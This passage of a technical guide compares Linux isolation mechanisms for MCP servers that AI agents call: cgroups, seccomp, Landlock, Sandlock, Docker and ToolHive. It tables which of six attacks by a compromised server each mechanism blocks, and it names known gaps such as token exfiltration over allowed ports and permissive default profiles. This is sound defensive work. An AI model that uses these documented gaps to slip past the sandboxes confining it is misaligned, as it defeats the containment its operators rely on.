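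From this they argue that any fixed limit works poorly, because a cap at the peak leaves over 90% of the memory unused nearly all the time, and a cap near the average kills the agent during ordinary work. Unused memory matters to a cloud provider that sets aside the full cap for each agent, but it matters little on Ana's laptop, where other programs can use it. A low cap can kill a process anywhere, but the damage was greater in their setup because the agent shared a container with its tools and lost its conversation too. A stdio server in its own cgroup can be killed without the client losing its conversation. A firm `memory.max` with some room above the expected peak is therefore reasonable for MCP servers. The git figures suggest that 512 MiB is plenty for everyday repository work, although cloning a very large repository could exceed it. A server that runs a project's tests may need several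 gigabytes.

Zheng and colleagues also built a controller that gives each shell command its own child cgroup. The agent can declare in advance whether a command will need much memory. If the kernel kills the command, the agent receives an explanation and can try one that needs less memory. When memory runs short, small programs loaded into the kernel slow low-priority work so that the kernel doesn't have to kill anything.

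They tested the slowing mechanism by replaying three recorded memory traces that together needed about 1,233 MB on a machine limited to 1,100 MB. Without the controller, the kernel killed one of the three processes. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. The test used no live agents, so it didn't show whether agents would declare their needs accurately or respond sensibly to the explanations. The prototype depended on kernel patches that were still under review. The design would suit commands that a server starts as child processes, such as git, better than it would suit work inside a long-running MCP server, where several calls share one process and the kernel can't measure each call's memory separately.

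### DeployStack's published limits

DeployStack runs stdio servers on machines it calls satellites. In production on Linux, it starts the servers through NsJail, a sandboxing tool that can set up namespaces, per-process limits and cgroups. DeployStack's documentation gives conflicting figures, and some pages describe planned limits alongside implemented ones.

| | Described as implemented | Planned |
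|---|---|---|
| Memory | 50 MB or 100 MB, depending on the page | 100 MB per server, through cgroups |
| Processor | 60 seconds in total | 0.1 of a core, through cgroups |
| Processes | 1 or 50 per server, depending on the page | 50 servers per satellite |
| Idle servers | stopped after 3 minutes | stopped after 5 minutes |

The lower figures come from the process management page and the higher ones from DeployStack's architecture page. DeployStack's *Satellite Backend Communication* describes the cgroup limits as if they already existed, but its status list marks process management and team isolation as planned. DeployStack's development overview marks the NsJail limits as completed and cgroups as planned.

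The implemented limits are therefore probably per-process. The 60-second limit also suggests this, since `cpu.max` limits the rate of processor use, not the total. Even a well-behaved server that steadily used 0.1 of a core would reach 60 seconds after ten minutes and be killed, whereas the planned limit would only slow it down. With per-process limits, a server with 50 processes of 100 MB each could use 5 GB. If the limit of one process is accurate, the repository server couldn't start git.

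DeployStack applies these limits only if the environment variable `NODE_ENV` is set to `production` and the machine runs Linux. Otherwise, such as when an operator forgets to set the variable, it still starts servers, but without limits or isolation, and passes them its full environment.

Stopping idle servers probably saves more memory than any of the caps. DeployStack's *November 2025 Release* (2025) puts an idle server at about 15 MB, so a hundred of them occupy 1.5 GB. Stopping ninety of them cuts the total to 150 MB, and a stopped server takes one or two seconds to restart. According to DeployStack's *Team Limits & Admin Tools*, the platform also limits how many stdio servers a team may install. This keeps the sum of the servers' individual limits under control.

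### What cgroups leave open

**Disk space.** `io.max` limits how fast a server writes but not the total amount it writes. At 10 MiB a second, the repository server could still write about 35 GiB in an hour and fill Ana's disk. To prevent this, the project needs a file-system quota or a separate fixed-size volume.

**Uncounted resources.** Heo describes memory accounting as "not completely water-tight". By default it omits huge pages, large blocks of memory that an administrator can set aside for programs such as databases. The kernel also counts shared data against whichever group loaded it first, so a file that Ana's editor has already read may not count toward the server's memory use. Cgroup v2 has no limit file for network bandwidth.

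The limits also don't cover work that the server delegates to a program outside its group. A server that can reach Docker's socket, for instance, can start containers whose memory is counted elsewhere in the cgroup tree.

A server could run up a large bill with a paid service while staying far below every cgroup limit, because the requests use almost no local memory or processor time. MCP Security Standard suggests a rate limit of 100 requests a minute in the server's own code. That helps against an agent stuck in a loop, but a compromised server can skip the check. A spending cap at the provider, or a proxy that counts requests, stays outside the attacker's control.

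Memory and processor limits can't prevent data theft. An SSH key is usually smaller than 4 KB, and an access token is smaller still, so a server can read and send either one under any limit that lets it work.

### The six attempts

The table again assumes that the attacker controls the server's code and that the server runs under Ana's account.

| Attempt | Cgroup alone | Cgroup and bubblewrap script |
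|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a private key | succeeds | stopped |
| 2. Write a file that another program runs | succeeds | stopped in Ana's home, partly open in the project folder |
| 3. Send the token to an unapproved host | succeeds | stopped, as are legitimate pushes |
| 4. Exhaust memory, processor time or process slots | succeeds if the server edits its own limits | stopped |
| 5. Attack the kernel | possible | possible |
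| 6. Return a false result | succeeds | succeeds |

Stopping attempt 4 requires both mechanisms, because the bubblewrap script prevents the server from reaching the files that set its limits. Neither offers much protection against attempt 5, because a kernel exploit may need very little memory or processor time.

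## System-call filters, Linux capabilities and Landlock

The bubblewrap script and the cgroup still let the repository server make almost any system call to the laptop's kernel. A seccomp filter can refuse some of those calls, and Landlock can limit which files and ports the remaining calls reach. An ordinary user can apply both, even on distributions that restrict user namespaces, because neither needs one. But a server that holds some of root's privileges can get around many limits, so the launcher has to remove those privileges first.

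### Root's privileges in 41 parts

Unix traditionally divided processes into two classes: root's, which bypassed the kernel's permission checks, and everyone else's. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into separate capabilities. Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* describes 41 of them. Each thread has its own set, and the kernel checks that set before a privileged operation. Several capabilities can undo the isolation described so far:

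| Capability | What it permits | What it undoes |
|---|---|---|
| `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | mounting, entering other namespaces and much else | the private file tree |
| `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | reading and writing other processes' memory | the separation between processes |
| `CAP_SYS_MODULE` | loading code into the kernel | everything |
| `CAP_SYS_RAWIO` | direct access to hardware and physical memory | everything |
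| `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` | ignoring file permissions | the separate user account |
| `CAP_SETUID` | switching to any account | the separate user account |
| `CAP_NET_ADMIN` | changing firewall rules and routes | network rules set inside the server's namespace |
| `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE` | raising resource limits | per-process limits |

The manual page says `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` can plausibly be called "the new root", because so many kernel checks depend on it. Removing every other capability but keeping this one achieves little.

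These capabilities are most dangerous in the laptop's original user namespace. A process in its own user namespace can't load kernel modules, but a repository server that kept `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` there could still remove the read-only mount over git's hooks and write to the hooks underneath. Bubblewrap drops all capabilities before it starts the server.

A stdio server launched normally from Ana's account has no capabilities and needs none. It gets capabilities if someone puts `sudo` in front of its command, or if it runs as root in a container that grants them.

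### The no-new-privileges flag

Dropping capabilities isn't enough, because a process can regain them by starting certain programs. `sudo` and `passwd` have a setuid bit that makes the kernel run them as root no matter who starts them. Other programs have capabilities attached to their files. A flaw in any of these programs can give an attacker root. In 2021, for example, researchers found a flaw in `sudo` that any local account could exploit.

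The `no_new_privs` flag closes this route. After a process sets it, `execve` can't grant the process new privileges, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*. `sudo` still starts, but without root privileges, so exploiting it gives an attacker no extra privileges. Child processes inherit the flag, and no process can unset it. Bubblewrap also sets the flag.

The flag blocks only privileges gained through `execve`. A process that already has `CAP_SETUID` can still switch accounts, and any process can receive an open file from another program over a Unix socket. A process can also create a user namespace and gain capabilities inside it. Servers that call `sudo` will fail, which is a good outcome for most MCP servers.

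Ana can check a running server through `/proc`:

```
$ grep -E 'CapEff|NoNewPrivs|Seccomp:' /proc/4242/status
CapEff:      0000000000000000
NoNewPrivs:  1
Seccomp:     2
```

The zeros mean that the process has no usable capabilities, and the 2 means that a seccomp filter is active.

### How a seccomp filter works

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs before each of a process's system calls. A process can install one only if it has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` or has the no-new-privileges flag set. Without that rule, an ordinary user could attach a filter to a setuid program and make some of its calls fail while it ran as root.

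1. The launcher sets the flag and passes the filter to the kernel, which rejects it if the program is invalid.
2. The launcher calls `execve`. The filter stays in place and also applies to git and any other child process.
3. At each system call, the kernel gives the filter the call's number, the processor architecture and the raw values of the arguments.
4. The filter returns an action. It can allow the call, log and allow it, return an error, pass the call to a supervising program, or kill the process.
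5. If several filters apply, the kernel takes the strictest result. A compromised server can add filters but can't remove one.

The filter can't follow pointers. Many calls take text or a structure as an argument, and what the program actually passes is a pointer, the memory address where the text begins. Opening Ana's key looks like this from both sides:

```
Server's call:    openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519", O_RDONLY)
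Filter's input:   257, -100, 0x7ffd1c2a9e40, 0
```

The third number is an address. The filter can't read the path stored there, so it can't distinguish the key from `README.md`. For the same reason, it can't check the destination of a `connect` call.

The restriction is deliberate, because a filter that read the path would face the same time-of-check/time-of-use race as a path check in the server's code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that filters avoid such races because they cannot dereference pointers. It also warns that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for exposing less of the kernel.

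Some useful facts do appear as plain numbers. The first argument of `socket` is the kind of connection, so a filter can refuse Unix sockets, as Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime does. A filter can also block the kernel's encryption interface, where the Copy Fail flaw was, because programs reach it through `socket`:

```
if the call doesn't use the standard 64-bit numbering:    kill the process
if the call is socket(AF_ALG, ...):                       return an error
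if the call is mount, ptrace, bpf, kexec_load
   or io_uring_setup:                                     return an error
otherwise:                                                allow
```

`AF_ALG` is the encryption interface. The first line matters because most 64-bit Intel and AMD systems also run 32-bit programs, which use different system-call numbers. Call 11 releases memory in a 64-bit program but starts a new program in a 32-bit one, so a filter that checks only the number can allow the wrong call. `io_uring_setup` is on the list because io_uring lets a program queue file and network operations in shared memory. The kernel then performs them without a separate system call for each, so the filter does not check them.

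### Refusing some calls or allowing only some

The filter above lists refused calls and allows everything else. Most servers run under such a list without changes, but the list becomes outdated as the kernel gains new calls. A filter that lists allowed calls refuses everything else, so it blocks new calls automatically, but it also blocks any call that whoever wrote it didn't know the server needed.

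The `clone3` call has caused trouble for both kinds. The older `clone` call creates threads and processes and takes its flags as a plain number, so a filter can allow ordinary threads while refusing new namespaces. Linux 5.3 added `clone3`, which takes its flags in a structure that the filter can't read. Container runtimes therefore have to block `clone3` entirely, according to *[PATCH v2 0/9] Landlock*, a proposal from May 2026. A list of refused calls written before Linux 5.3 would let a server create namespaces through `clone3`.

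Blocking `clone3` broke programs in 2021, when a new version of the GNU C library began using it to start ordinary threads. The library falls back to `clone` if the kernel reports that `clone3` doesn't exist. Many container filters didn't have the new call on their allowed list and returned "not permitted", so the library didn't fall back and programs couldn't start threads. Changing the filters to return the "doesn't exist" error fixed the problem.

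A filter can also refuse a call that a server needs. For example, a browser-automation server may fail if the filter blocks the creation of new namespaces, which Chrome's sandbox needs. Turning off Chrome's sandbox removes the error but exposes the server to every web page that the agent visits.

A server restricted to a list of allowed system calls can work on one machine and fail on another. For example, a program can usually read the current time from memory that Linux shares with it, without making a system call. On a machine with a different clock source, the same request requires a system call. If Ana built the list by recording the server's calls on her laptop, a colleague's copy may fail the first time it checks the clock.

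To build a list of allowed system calls, Ana can start with a filter that logs calls and lets them through. She then has to exercise every tool, including pushes and failed logins, because the log contains only the calls that occurred. The list must also cover git and the programs that git starts. While she tests the list, it is usually better for the filter to return errors than to kill the process, since a server can often report an error to the client.

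For a third-party server that updates every few weeks, a list of refused calls is more practical than a list of allowed ones. Even a short list of refused calls can block access to the interfaces behind several recent kernel flaws. A list of allowed calls makes sense for a server that Ana's organization builds itself and can test before each release. UT Austin's slides recommend one for grading jobs, where the operator also controls what the job runs.

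### Landlock's rules for files

Landlock checks the file itself, which seccomp can't do. A process uses it to restrict itself and its future children. In practice, a launcher restricts itself and then becomes the server:

1. The launcher creates a ruleset that names the kinds of action to control, such as reading files or connecting to TCP ports. The kernel will deny these unless a rule allows them. With one exception, actions that the ruleset doesn't name stay allowed.
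2. It adds rules. For files, it opens a directory and passes the descriptor, so the rule refers to the directory itself and not to a piece of text.
3. It sets the no-new-privileges flag.
4. It calls `landlock_restrict_self` and then `execve`. From then on, the process can add restrictions but can't remove any.

Rules for the repository server might be:

```
/usr, /opt/repo, /etc    read and execute
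/home/ana/shop           read, write, create and delete
/tmp/mcp-repo            read, write, create and delete
/dev/null                read and write
TCP port 443             connect
UDP port 53              send (to look up host names)
```

When the server opens a file, the kernel follows all links and checks the directories above the real file. It blocks access to `/home/ana/.ssh` through a link in the project, and to a sibling folder such as `shop-private`. As with `openat2`, the kernel checks and opens the file in a single operation. The same rules apply to Git.

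A server can apply these rules to itself before it reads its first message, which protects against later exploits of flaws in its code. A malicious package would skip that step, so the launcher should apply the rules to untrusted servers. A server that restricts itself may also leave some of its threads unrestricted on older kernels, where the restriction covers only the calling thread and its future children. A Node or Java server has several threads running before its own code starts.

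Landlock can't yet restrict some operations, including reading a file's size and dates and changing its permissions (Salaün, 2026). A server confined by Landlock can therefore learn that Ana's key exists and make it readable to other accounts on the laptop, although the server still can't open the key itself. In the bubblewrap sandbox, the server can't do either, because the key isn't in the sandbox's file tree.

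Landlock's file rules only grant access, so if one rule makes the project folder writable, another can't make `.git/hooks` read-only. Ana would have to grant write access to each of the other subfolders instead, which would stop the server from creating files at the top of the project. A read-only mount over `.git/hooks` avoids this problem. A launcher that uses both mounts and Landlock has to set up the mounts first, because a process with Landlock file restrictions can't change mounts.

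Salaün, who created Landlock, argues that namespaces weren't designed for access control and lack fine-grained restrictions. They can't, for example, let a process create files but not delete them. But a mount namespace hides a home directory more completely than Landlock does, so it is worth using both.

### Ports, sockets and signals

Landlock's network rules restrict connections by port, not by host. A server allowed to connect to port 443 can reach both `git.example.com` and an attacker's web server on that port, so attempt 3 still works unless the rules forbid all connections. The TCP rules also don't cover related protocols such as SCTP and MPTCP. A seccomp filter can block those, because the protocol is a plain number in the `socket` call.

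Until July 2026, a flaw in Landlock's TCP rules let a confined process connect to ports that the rules denied. TCP Fast Open lets a program open a connection and send its first data in one step, and the kernel's code for this never ran the check that Landlock relied on. Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/security/landlock, branch v7.2-rc5* (2026) contains the fix, which its author also marked for older supported kernels. The same log records a fix for a similar gap in the limits on signals.

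Landlock can also limit communication between processes on the laptop. It can stop the server from connecting to Unix sockets outside its sandbox or sending signals to processes there, such as a signal that would kill Ana's editor. It automatically prevents the server from reading other programs' memory through the debugging interface. This restriction also protects the client's environment variables in `/proc`.

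### Version levels

Landlock's features arrived gradually, and a program can ask the kernel which level it supports.

| Level | What it added | Linux version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | file and directory access | 5.13 |
| 2 | moving files between directories | 5.19 |
| 3 | shortening files | 6.2 |
| 4 | TCP ports | 6.7 |
| 5 | commands to devices | 6.10 |
| 6 | signals and abstract Unix sockets | 6.12 |
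| 7 | control over logging | 6.15 |
| 8 | restricting all threads of a process at once | after 6.18 |
| 9 | Unix sockets with a file path | by 7.2 |
| 10 | UDP ports | 7.2 |
| 11 | setting no-new-privileges in the same call | 7.3 |
| 12 | namespaces and capabilities | probably 7.4 |

Ubuntu 24.04 originally shipped with kernel 6.8, which has Landlock level 4. On that kernel, Landlock can't stop the repository server from connecting to Ana's systemd socket and using it to start a program outside the sandbox. It also can't stop the server from sending the token over UDP, whatever the TCP rules are.

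Level 12 solves the `clone3` problem because Landlock checks the namespace operation itself, without having to read the call's arguments. Level 12 isn't among the changes submitted for Linux 7.3 (Salaün, 2026, *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*). The first release candidate of Linux 7.4 came out in early November 2026 (sk, 2026, *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC1 is Officially Released*).

Salaün recommends that programs use whatever level of Landlock the kernel supports and skip the restrictions it doesn't. The documentation's sample code continues without any restriction if the kernel has no Landlock support. This is sensible for a trusted program, such as an image viewer that uses Landlock as some protection against its own bugs. It is the wrong default for launching an untrusted server, because the user sees a policy that the kernel isn't enforcing. A launcher for MCP servers should check for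 the level its policy needs and refuse to start the server if the kernel's level is lower.

A program can use Landlock without administrator rights, but enabling Landlock on a system requires them, because it must be built into the kernel and included in the list of security modules that load at startup.

### AppArmor and SELinux

AppArmor and SELinux also let the kernel check each access against a policy, but an administrator writes the policy and a user can't normally change it. AppArmor usually attaches its rules to a program's path. SELinux labels every process and file, and its policy lists which labels may interact. Both suit an organization that manages many laptops, since the rules apply even if a developer launches a server carelessly. However, someone with administrator rights has to write and maintain a profile for each server. Both can also conflict with the no-new-privileges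 flag, because a security module might not tighten its rules at `execve` once the flag is set, so an administrator should test the profile with the launcher that Ana actually uses.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) describes an open-source sandbox for AI agents' code that combines Landlock and seccomp under one policy. The sandbox needs no root access, container images, cgroups or namespaces. Zheng, one of its two developers, also led the AgentCgroup study.

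Sandlock gives rules that are fixed before the program starts, such as a list of readable folders or allowed TCP ports, to Landlock or seccomp, and the kernel enforces them alone. Other decisions depend on values that exist only while the program runs, such as the host it tries to contact. For those, the seccomp filter pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox.

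The supervisor can read the server's memory, so it can follow pointers. This brings back the race that seccomp avoids, because another thread could change the address after the supervisor checked it. Sandlock prevents this by never letting the original call continue:

1. The server calls `connect`, and the kernel pauses it.
2. The supervisor copies the destination address out of the server's memory once and confirms that the calling process still exists.
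3. It checks the copy against the allowed hosts.
4. If the host is allowed, the supervisor duplicates the server's socket and makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address.
5. The server receives the result as if its own call had succeeded.

Sandlock looks up each allowed host name once, at startup, and keeps that address. An attacker can't redirect the name later, but an MCP server that runs all day may lose its connection if the host moves to a new address. Sandlock can also restrict web requests by method and path. To restrict encrypted requests this way, the MCP server must trust a certificate that lets a local proxy read them.

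The supervisor can't run `execve` on the server's behalf, so Sandlock freezes every thread and process that shares the caller's memory, reads the arguments and then lets the call continue. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call. Wang and Zheng warn that matching program names doesn't contain an attacker, who can rename a tool. They use the arguments to detect when an agent moves from one phase of its work to another. For example, Sandlock can allow network access while the agent installs packages and remove it when the tests begin.

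Sandlock can also hold a program's file changes in a separate folder until someone accepts or discards them. This would help with attempt 2, because Ana could notice a changed build script before it reached her project. But reviewing a long commit history of small edits would be tedious, and she might start accepting everything.

### What Sandlock's developers measured

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on one workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U and 8 GB of memory, running Linux 6.18. They compared it with an unconfined run and with Docker running as root.

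| Test | Unconfined | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting `/bin/echo`, median of 20 runs | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 44 times Sandlock's |
| Redis writes per second, median of 5 runs | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of unconfined |
| Redis reads per second, median of 5 runs | 73,900 | 74,200 | about 76% of unconfined |
| 256-byte round trip, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The small differences between the unconfined and Sandlock results for Redis, an in-memory database, are within the variation between runs. But that test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so the kernel handled nearly all the work without the supervisor. The 256-byte test shows the overhead when the supervisor relays each message, with both ends of the connection running in a sandbox. A policy that limits the repository server to `git.example.com` needs the supervisor, but the extra 35 µs hardly matters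 for a push to a remote host, which takes far longer.

Docker's slow start wouldn't matter much for a stdio server either, because the client usually starts it once per session. It would matter if every tool call ran in its own sandbox, which is how Wang and Zheng suggest using Sandlock with MCP. The repository server could then run a search with no network access and a push with access to one host. A compromised server could skip the per-call sandbox and run git directly, so it would also need a sandbox around the whole server.

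They also ran ten checks that the sandbox followed its policy, and all passed. The checks covered reads and writes inside and outside the permitted folders, connections to listed and unlisted hosts, and the limits on memory and processes. They show that the rules work in ordinary use, but none involved an attacker trying to break out. Python, Node, make and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

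Bubblewrap would have been a more useful comparison for Ana than Docker. Wang and Zheng's feature table lists about 30 ms for bubblewrap and firejail, a similar tool, but their startup test didn't include either.

Sandlock's scope excludes kernel flaws, side channels and deliberate exhaustion of resources that the whole kernel shares. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers on one machine. They also say cgroups remain stronger than Sandlock against code that tries to exhaust memory. Sandlock's memory cap counts only the address space a program requests through certain calls, so it misses memory that grows in other ways. Node and Java would probably need a generous cap, as with the per-process limits.

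Sandlock requires Landlock level 6 or higher, so it won't start on Ubuntu 24.04's original kernel. It also requires trusting the supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox with Ana's permissions and processes data from the server. A flaw in the supervisor could let an attacker escape the sandbox.

### The six attempts

In this table, the attacker controls the server's code and the kernel supports Landlock level 10. The last column adds the seccomp filter and Landlock's file rules to the bubblewrap script and the cgroup.

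| Attempt | Seccomp filter | Landlock | Sandlock | All four mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a private key | succeeds | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| 2. Write a file that another program runs | succeeds | stopped in Ana's home, open in the project folder | the same, unless Ana reviews the changes | stopped in Ana's home, partly open in the project folder |
| 3. Send the token to an unapproved host | succeeds | succeeds on any allowed port | stopped if the policy names hosts | stopped, as are legitimate pushes |
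| 4. Exhaust memory, processor time or process slots | succeeds | succeeds | limited, but weaker than a cgroup | stopped |
| 5. Attack the kernel | harder | possible | harder | harder |
| 6. Return a false result | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Against attempt 5, a system-call filter helps only if the flaw is in kernel code that the filter makes unreachable. The server must be able to open files, allocate memory and start git, so flaws in the kernel code that handles those calls remain exposed.

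## Containers: combining the kernel mechanisms

The launch script for the repository server now needs bubblewrap options, a cgroup, a system-call filter and Landlock rules. A container tool such as Docker sets up namespaces, a cgroup and a filter with one command. It also starts the server from an image, a packaged file system of the server's programs and libraries, so Ana doesn't have to work out which of her laptop's directories the server needs.

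### From the configuration to the first tool call

To run the repository server in a container, Ana makes `docker` the command in her client's configuration:

```
"repository": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": ["run", "-i", "--rm", "-e", "REPO_TOKEN",
           "-v", "/home/ana/shop:/home/ana/shop",
           "example/repo-server:1.4", "/home/ana/shop"],
  "env": {"REPO_TOKEN": "..."}
}
```

1. The client creates the stdio pipes and starts the `docker` command. This command doesn't run the server. It sends a request through a Unix socket to the Docker daemon, a background program that manages containers and normally runs as root.
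2. The daemon looks for the image and downloads it if the laptop has no copy. It puts an empty writable layer over the image's files, so the server can appear to change them without altering the image.
3. The daemon calls a runtime, usually a program named runc. The runtime creates the namespaces and the cgroup, makes the image the root of the server's file tree and attaches the project folder.
4. The runtime drops most capabilities, installs the seccomp filter and calls `execve` to start the server.
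5. The daemon relays bytes between the server's standard input and output and the `docker` command, which passes them on to the client.
6. The client and server exchange the same JSON messages as without a container. On the first `read_file` call, the server opens `README.md` in the attached folder.

The `-i` option keeps the server's input open. Many Docker examples add `-t`, which attaches a terminal. This corrupts MCP messages by mixing standard error into standard output and altering line endings. The `-e` option copies the token from the `docker` command's environment into the container. The sample configuration in Docker's *Securing Model Context Protocol* (2025) sets a key in the client's `env` but has no `-e`, so the key would not reach the server.

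By default, the daemon also saves everything the server writes to standard output in a log file on the laptop. For an MCP server, that includes the contents of every file it returns. `--log-driver=none` turns this off.

The server is no longer a child of the client, which complicates shutdown. `docker` forwards `SIGTERM` to the container, but it can't forward `SIGKILL`, so a client that sends `SIGKILL` to `docker` may leave a compromised server running. The client can have Docker write the container's ID to a file with `--cidfile` and then stop that container with `docker kill`.

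### What Docker does without being asked

| Protection | Docker's default | How to request more |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop's files | hidden, except folders the user attaches | attach fewer |
| Processes, hostname, shared memory | private | |
| Capabilities | 14 of 41 remain | `--cap-drop=ALL` |
| System-call filter | a general list | a custom profile |
| Account | root, unless the image names another | `--user` |
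| User namespace | off | a daemon setting, or rootless mode |
| No-new-privileges flag | off | `--security-opt no-new-privileges` |
| Image files | writable | `--read-only` |
| Outgoing network | open | `--network none` |
| Memory, processor time, processes | no limit | `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` |

The defaults hide the laptop's files well but don't stop attempts 3, 4 and 6. A compromised server can send its token to any host and return false results. It can also use up the laptop's memory, because a container has no resource limits unless the user sets them, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*.

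The account matters because Docker leaves user namespaces off, so root in the container is also account 0 on the laptop. The remaining capabilities include `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`, which lets the server ignore file permissions in any folder Ana attaches. Docker recommends removing every capability a program doesn't explicitly need, and few MCP servers need any.

### A hardened launch

This script replaces `docker` as the command in the client's configuration:

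```
#!/bin/bash
shop=/home/ana/shop
options=(
  # Keep input open, delete the container at exit, forward signals
  -i --rm --init --log-driver=none

  # Ana's account number instead of root
  --user 1000:1000

  # No capabilities, and no way to regain them
  --cap-drop=ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges

  # Read-only image, with a small temporary folder
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=64m

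  # One folder: writable, except git's hooks and settings
  --mount type=bind,src=$shop,dst=$shop
  --mount type=bind,src=$shop/.git,dst=$shop/.git
  --mount type=bind,src=$shop/.git/hooks,dst=$shop/.git/hooks,readonly
  --mount type=bind,src=$shop/.git/config,dst=$shop/.git/config,readonly
  --workdir $shop --env HOME=/tmp

  # An empty network namespace
  --network none

  # 512 MiB without swap, half a processor, 64 processes and threads
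  --memory=512m --memory-swap=512m --cpus=0.5 --pids-limit=64
)
exec docker run "${options[@]}" example/repo-server@sha256:... /home/ana/shop
```

The last line identifies the image by its digest, a checksum of its contents. The publisher can later attach a version tag such as `1.4` to a different image. Pinning the digest prevents an unnoticed change, but Ana then has to replace the digest to get security fixes. Updating her laptop doesn't update git inside the image.

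`--memory-swap` sets the total of memory and swap. If Ana left it out, the container could use another 512 MiB of swap. `--init` starts a small program as process 1, because Linux normally discards a `SIGTERM` sent to process 1 if that process has no handler for it. `--mount` fails if the project folder doesn't exist, whereas the shorter `-v` creates an empty folder and starts the server anyway.

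The script doesn't pass `REPO_TOKEN` because a server without network access can't use it. Pushing to `git.example.com` requires controlled network access from the container and a safer way to supply the token.

| Attempt | Default launch | Hardened launch | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a private key | stopped | stopped | nothing, because neither launch attaches the key |
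| 2. Write a file that another program runs | open in the project folder | partly open in the project folder | read-only mounts over git's hooks and settings |
| 3. Send the token to an unapproved host | succeeds | stopped, as are legitimate pushes | `--network none`, and no token |
| 4. Exhaust memory, processor time or process slots | succeeds | stopped | the four limits |
| 5. Attack the kernel or isolation software | harder than without a container | harder still | `--user`, `--cap-drop`, `no-new-privileges` |
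| 6. Return a false result | succeeds | succeeds | nothing |

`--read-only` contributes less than its popularity in hardening guides suggests, because with `--rm` Docker deletes the writable layer, including any changes to the image's files, when the server exits. It is more useful in a container that runs for weeks, where a compromised server could replace its own programs and wait for someone to use them. It also prevents the server from filling the laptop's disk through the writable layer, although the server can still do so through the project folder.

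### Rootful and rootless containers

A rootful daemon runs as root, and an administrator usually lets Ana use it by adding her account to the `docker` group. Docker warns that only trusted users should control the daemon, because anyone who does can mount the machine's whole file system in a container and change any file. Any program running under Ana's account can do the same. Installing Docker this way to confine the repository server may therefore make her laptop less secure, because if she launches ten other servers directly, each of them can become root through the daemon.

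In rootless mode, the daemon and its containers run inside a user namespace under Ana's own account. Podman, a similar tool without a central daemon, can also work this way.

| | Rootful | Rootless |
|---|---|---|
| Root inside the container | root on the laptop, unless remapped | Ana's account |
| What an escape reaches at first | the whole machine | Ana's files and programs |
| What control of the container tool gives | root | what Ana can already do |
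| Resource limits | applied | may need an administrator to delegate control |
| Requirement | a root daemon | unprivileged user namespaces |

An escape from a rootless container still exposes Ana's SSH key, which may be the most valuable thing on a one-person laptop. Running containers rootless helps more on a shared machine.

In rootless mode, account 0 inside the container maps to Ana's account on the host, while account 1000 maps to a spare account without write access to her project. She would therefore change the hardened script to use `--user 0:0` with rootless Docker or `--userns=keep-id` with Podman. Running as "root" is acceptable here because the process has no capabilities and the kernel checks Ana's permissions when the process opens her files. She should also confirm that the resource limits took effect, because rootless Docker ignores them on systems where it can't manage cgroups.

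Rootless containers depend on user namespaces, which some administrators disable. In July 2026, Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) described a kernel flaw that attackers could exploit only if they could create network namespaces, which ordinary users of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 can do through user namespaces. Red Hat suggested disabling user namespaces as a workaround, but this broke rootless Podman. It told anyone who relied on user namespaces to prioritize the kernel update instead. For a personal laptop that is updated promptly, rootless mode is probably the better choice.

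### ToolHive

Few people will write a 30-line script for each server. ToolHive, an open-source program from the company Stacklok, starts MCP servers in containers through Docker or Podman. It can also build an image for a server published only as an ordinary package.

A permission profile lists what a server may reach. According to Stacklok's *Custom permissions*, a server has no access to the host's files by default. A profile for the repository server would be:

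```
{
  "write": ["/home/ana/shop"],
  "network": {"outbound": {
    "insecure_allow_all": false,
    "allow_host": ["git.example.com"],
    "allow_port": [443]
  }}
}
```

Ana would start it with:

```
thv run --isolate-network --read-only-rootfs \
  --permission-profile repo.json \
  --secret repo-token,target=REPO_TOKEN \
  example/repo-server:1.4 -- /home/ana/shop
```

According to Stacklok's *Network isolation*, ToolHive has turned on network isolation by default since version 0.30.1 and sends the server's web traffic through a filtering proxy. The protection depends on the profile. If Ana passes no profile and the server isn't in ToolHive's registry, ToolHive uses a built-in profile that permits web connections to every host. It still blocks connections to the laptop, but attempt 3 succeeds. A user who sees that isolation is on could easily miss how much the built-in profile permits.

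The command includes `--isolate-network`, even though it matches the default, so that ToolHive refuses to start the server if someone later adds `--network host`. Without the explicit option, ToolHive would drop the isolation and only log a warning.

ToolHive encrypts the secrets it stores and can fetch secrets from the password manager 1Password. This keeps them out of the client's configuration file, but a server still receives its secrets as environment variables, so a compromised server can read them. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *ToolHive* that container isolation takes little work on a laptop, while access rules for individual users and audit logs require connecting ToolHive to an organization's existing identity and monitoring systems.

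### Docker's MCP gateway

Docker's gateway is a proxy between AI applications and their MCP servers. Each application connects only to the gateway, which starts the servers in containers, supplies their credentials and forwards calls. Docker documents these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Processors per server | 1 |
| Memory per server | 2 GB |
| Source of secrets | Docker Desktop's secret store |
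| Scanning messages for secrets | on |
| Logging tool calls | on |
| Blocking forbidden network access | off |
| Checking image signatures | off |

A log excerpt from Collabnix, a community site, shows the gateway also starting a server with `--init` and `no-new-privileges`. The 2 GB memory limit is high for a laptop, since four servers using that much each would fill Ana's 8 GiB.

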